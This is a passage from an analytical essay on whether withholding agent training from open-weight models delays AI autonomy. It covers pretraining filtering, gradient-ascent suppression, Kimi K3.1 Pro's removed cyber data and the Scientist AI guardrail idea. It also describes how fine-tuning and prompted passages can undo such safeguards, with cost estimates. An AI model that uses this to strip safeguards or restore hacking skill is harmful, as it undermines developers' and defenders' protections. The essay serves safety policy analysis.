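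Filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when it was in the prompt, a weakness that matters for agents. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is modest, and that an attacker could train for longer at little extra cost. Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $230 at November's H200 price of $6.88 an hour. They expect training data to be the harder problem for an attacker. The attack used 24,453 specialist documents from an existing research collection, whose creators reported spending over $200,000 to make their datasets and tests.

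### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

A model trained on filtered data doesn't know the removed subject but can still learn it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026) went further and trained models to be actively bad at predicting text on an unwanted subject, using medicine as a harmless stand-in.

They removed the most medical documents from the pretraining data, up to 20% of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of the removed documents. Leaving aside the details of the optimizer, that step changes the weights $\theta$ as follows:

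$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta_t\,\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; \mathcal{D}_F)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_F$ is the set of removed medical documents, $\ell$ is the model's loss in predicting them, $\eta_t$ is the current learning rate and $c$ sets the strength of the suppression. The update raises the loss because it has a plus sign where ordinary training has a minus sign.

To measure resistance, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical literature. They counted how many tokens each model needed before it could predict new PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model does. They also tested a standard unlearning method, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model.

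| Parameters | Filtering only | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression | Suppression compared with filtering only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13M tokens | 0.17M | 0.39M | 3 times as many |
| 224 million | 0.12M | 0.17M | 0.47M | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12M | 0.16M | 1.58M | 14 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10M | 0.15M | 2.09M | 20 times |

The advantage grows with model size. If it kept growing, suppression might become a serious obstacle in large models, but the largest model tested has about 1/3,000 as many parameters as Kimi K3.

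The absolute numbers are still tiny. Two million tokens is less than LIMI's 78 trajectories contain and about one ten-thousandth of the largest model's pretraining data. Training on that much data would cost an attacker very little.

The table also seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtering alone resisted 300 million tokens. The most likely reason is that the table measures how well a model predicts medical prose, which can improve a lot as the model picks up vocabulary and style, without it learning many facts. Similarly, the loss of Han's coding models fell long before they began to act like agents. On medical questions, the suppressed models stayed worse than the filtered ones even after longer attacks, which ran to 0.08% of pretraining, or roughly 16 million tokens for the largest model. The table's token counts therefore probably understate how much training it takes to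 restore useful knowledge.

### Is acting like knowing medicine?

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering should work for precise facts, because a model learns them from a small share of its training documents, which a filter can remove. Filtering doesn't reliably prevent general tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to attempt harmful requests, because these need no precise knowledge. Similarly, Casper and colleagues report in their survey that filtering can build durable safeguards when it covers an entire field of science or engineering. They leave open whether it works for harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones.

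Acting fits neither category neatly. An agent needs some specific habits, such as submitting its work and trying a different edit after a failed test, and the base models in the ASAP tests were weak at these. NVIDIA's mid-training experiment and Yandex's pretraining results also suggest that models learn something from trajectories that they don't learn from other text. To that extent, there is something specific for a filter to remove.

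Most other agent skills are also reasoning and programming skills. To fix a bug, an agent has to understand the report, guess a cause, predict what a command will do, read an error message and revise its guess. A model can learn these skills from textbooks, programming forums, debugging guides and ordinary shell logs. Removing all such text from the training data would also remove much of what makes the model worth releasing.

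Suppression runs into the same difficulty. In the largest DETER model, loss rose by 4.09 on medical questions, 0.59 on biology questions (the nearest subject the researchers wanted to keep), and only 0.16 on general questions. If developers used trajectories as the text to suppress, the nearest subjects would be programming and step-by-step reasoning, which developers most want to preserve. A useful assistant should be able to write every line of a trajectory, and only the way the lines follow from one another is unwanted.

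An attacker would also face no equivalent of the strongest practical obstacle in *Deep Ignorance*, which is that specialist biology documents are expensive to collect. Agent trajectories are free to download, and a program can generate more overnight.

The attacker could also put some of the missing skill into the prompt. A filtered model can use a biology passage it never saw in training, and a weak agent can follow a worked example or use a scaffold that warns it when it repeats itself. In the ASAP tests, changing only the log format raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score by 29 points.

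Researchers could largely settle this question by pretraining a model with DETER's method, using agent trajectories as the suppressed text, and then counting how many demonstrations it takes to make the model an agent. No one appears to have tried this. If the model needed 20 times as many demonstrations as a filtered model, and its reasoning were intact, withholding would look much more effective than it does now.

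### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the return of hacking skill

While developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large model it has already released, Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and reinforcement-learning environments, and tried to preserve general coding skill. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company's stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

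Moonshot tested the resulting model on finding and exploiting real software flaws. A similar version without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin.

The new training thus raised the hacking score by about 57 points with the cyber material left in, and by about 48 points, five-sixths as much, with it removed. Writing an exploit depends on reading code closely, running experiments and persisting through failures, and a model that trains heavily on ordinary software work gets better at all of these.

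This may be partly because Moonshot started removing data late. The company's announcement on its Kimi site describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with far more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. Removing data at that stage couldn't undo what K3 had already learned. Filtering from the start of pretraining, as in *Deep Ignorance*, might have been more effective.

Outside tests also show a large jump between the two versions. British and American government evaluators tested K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, on three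 newer simulated networks. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to do so, though neither model completed the hardest of the three.

Moonshot withheld one subject and kept the agent training. A developer who withholds agent training does the reverse, but both cases depend on whether an ability stays absent when closely related training continues. A developer might avoid all agent data and still train a model intensively to write patches, interpret errors and check its own work. Kimi-Dev's training before agent fine-tuning included much of this, and the model then needed far fewer demonstrations.

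No one seems to have published a measurement of how much fine-tuning would restore the 9.5 points that Moonshot gave up. A would-be hacker may have little reason to try, because DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's own test, above the restricted model. One developer's restraint achieves very little when anyone can download a rival model that scores higher.

### The case for AI that isn't an agent

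The best-known proposal for deliberately non-agentic AI is the Scientist AI, described by Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that companies should build it instead of heading straight for general-purpose agents. It would "explain the world from observations, as opposed to taking actions in it". One part would generate theories to account for the data, another would answer questions using those theories, and both would track their uncertainty.

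Bengio and colleagues want a system whose training gives it no goals of its own, which is more ambitious than leaving agent trajectories out of an ordinary language model's training. Pretraining still teaches an ordinary model to imitate text by people who have goals, and conversation training teaches it to please users. The small experiments on agent fine-tuning provide little evidence about whether a system without goals is possible.

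They are more relevant to what would happen if someone released such a system's weights. A simple program could ask the system which command would most likely fix a bug, run the command, add the result to the system's observations and ask again. If the answers were good enough, the program and the system together would be an agent, with goals supplied by whoever wrote the program. A Scientist AI would therefore need either secure weights or controls on its use.

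Bengio and colleagues also suggest that Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail if others build agents anyway. It would estimate whether an agent's proposed action would cause harm, so that a separate program could block the action. This would work even if others don't refrain from building agents, as long as the people running the agent want a guardrail.

The essayist Gwern Branwen made the classic argument against relying on such restraint in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Branwen defines a tool as a system that only informs or predicts, leaving people to act. Branwen first argues on economic grounds that agents will "by definition be better at actions than Tool AIs", so users who want something done will prefer them. Every pause for a human decision takes time and costs money.

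Second, agency also improves thinking. A system that can choose what to look up, which calculation to run and when to stop will reach better answers than one that must work with whatever it has. So even people who only want knowledge have a reason to build agents.

The results on small models are mixed. Yu and colleagues' model became much better at competition mathematics after learning to use a code interpreter, but it did worse on LiveCodeBench than the original model did without tools. DeepSeek's V3.2-Speciale excelled in olympiads without any agent tasks in its reinforcement learning. Access to actions therefore doesn't guarantee better answers, and models don't always need it to produce them.

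The market evidence for Branwen's argument is stronger. Developers of open-weight models now spend heavily to gain a few points on agent benchmarks. A company that released only tools would leave the demand for agents to its competitors, or to whoever fine-tuned its models first. The premises about cost and data assume that someone would want to restore the missing skill, and Branwen's argument explains why they would.

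Still, a delay can be worthwhile even when there is an incentive to build agents. Researchers who work on tamper resistance mostly accept that they can't prevent harmful fine-tuning entirely. Casper and colleagues write, "With enough fine-tuning on enough data, safeguards for any model can be undone." They conclude that defenders can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous, and they judge a method by whether it does that.

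### What a delay could be worth

A rough formula shows when withholding buys any time. Let $T_{\text{train}}$ be the time until someone restores the agent skill and shares the result, and let $T_{\text{rival}}$ be the time until another developer releases an equally good open agent. Then

$$\text{delay} = \min(T_{\text{train}},\ T_{\text{rival}})$$

If outsiders need three months to retrain a model but a rival releases an equivalent agent next week, withholding agent training delays autonomy by only one week. If a better open agent is already available, there is no delay. Stronger tamper resistance increases only the retraining time, $T_{\text{train}}$, and agreement among developers increases only the time until a rival release, $T_{\text{rival}}$, so neither helps much without the other.

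For a coding model of ordinary size, $T_{\text{train}}$ is now probably a matter of weeks. The DeepSWE agent's reinforcement learning took six days. SERA's developers spent months finding a cheap recipe, but anyone can now reuse it. $T_{\text{train}}$ would be longer for a model with trillions of parameters, because fewer groups could train it, and for an agent whose work programs can't grade. These are rough judgments, because no one has tested how long this takes with a new frontier model.

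Even a few months' delay can help people who defend computer systems. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier on offensive cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The institute values the gap because it "gives advance notice of when frontier capabilities will be available" without a closed model's protections. In that time, software companies can use the closed model to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers have an equally capable open one. Time horizons on METR's tasks double about every 3.6 months, so a lag of 4 to 7 months equals between one and two doublings.

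A delay of months helps people much less if they can't act on the warning. A hospital with old software and no security staff may be just as exposed after the delay as before it. Delay also does little against attackers for whom existing agents are good enough.

Withholding agent training would give governments and outside evaluators time to test a model before capable versions of it spread, but only if they also test it after fine-tuning. The released model would look like a weak agent, so testing it only as released could make it seem safer than it will be a month later. Casper and colleagues call for evaluations that include tampering for this reason. Their survey also discusses staged release, in which a developer offers limited access first and publishes the weights later. A developer who finds a problem during the limited stage can still change the model.

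Withholding agent training also has drawbacks, mainly for people with no harmful intent. A small business that wants a local coding assistant has to pay for fine-tuning or use a rival developer's model. Safety researchers lose a convenient agent to study. A well-funded attacker can easily afford the same fine-tuning.

Before releasing such a model, its developer could measure much of the delay. A small team could fine-tune the model on public trajectories, with a fixed budget and a one-month deadline, and test the resulting agent on tasks that take from minutes to days. If the team produced a strong agent in the first week for $5,000, outsiders could probably do so too. If the agent still failed at long tasks after the team had spent $500,000, the developer would have some evidence that withholding agent training delays autonomy meaningfully, at least until better demonstrations or training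 methods appear.
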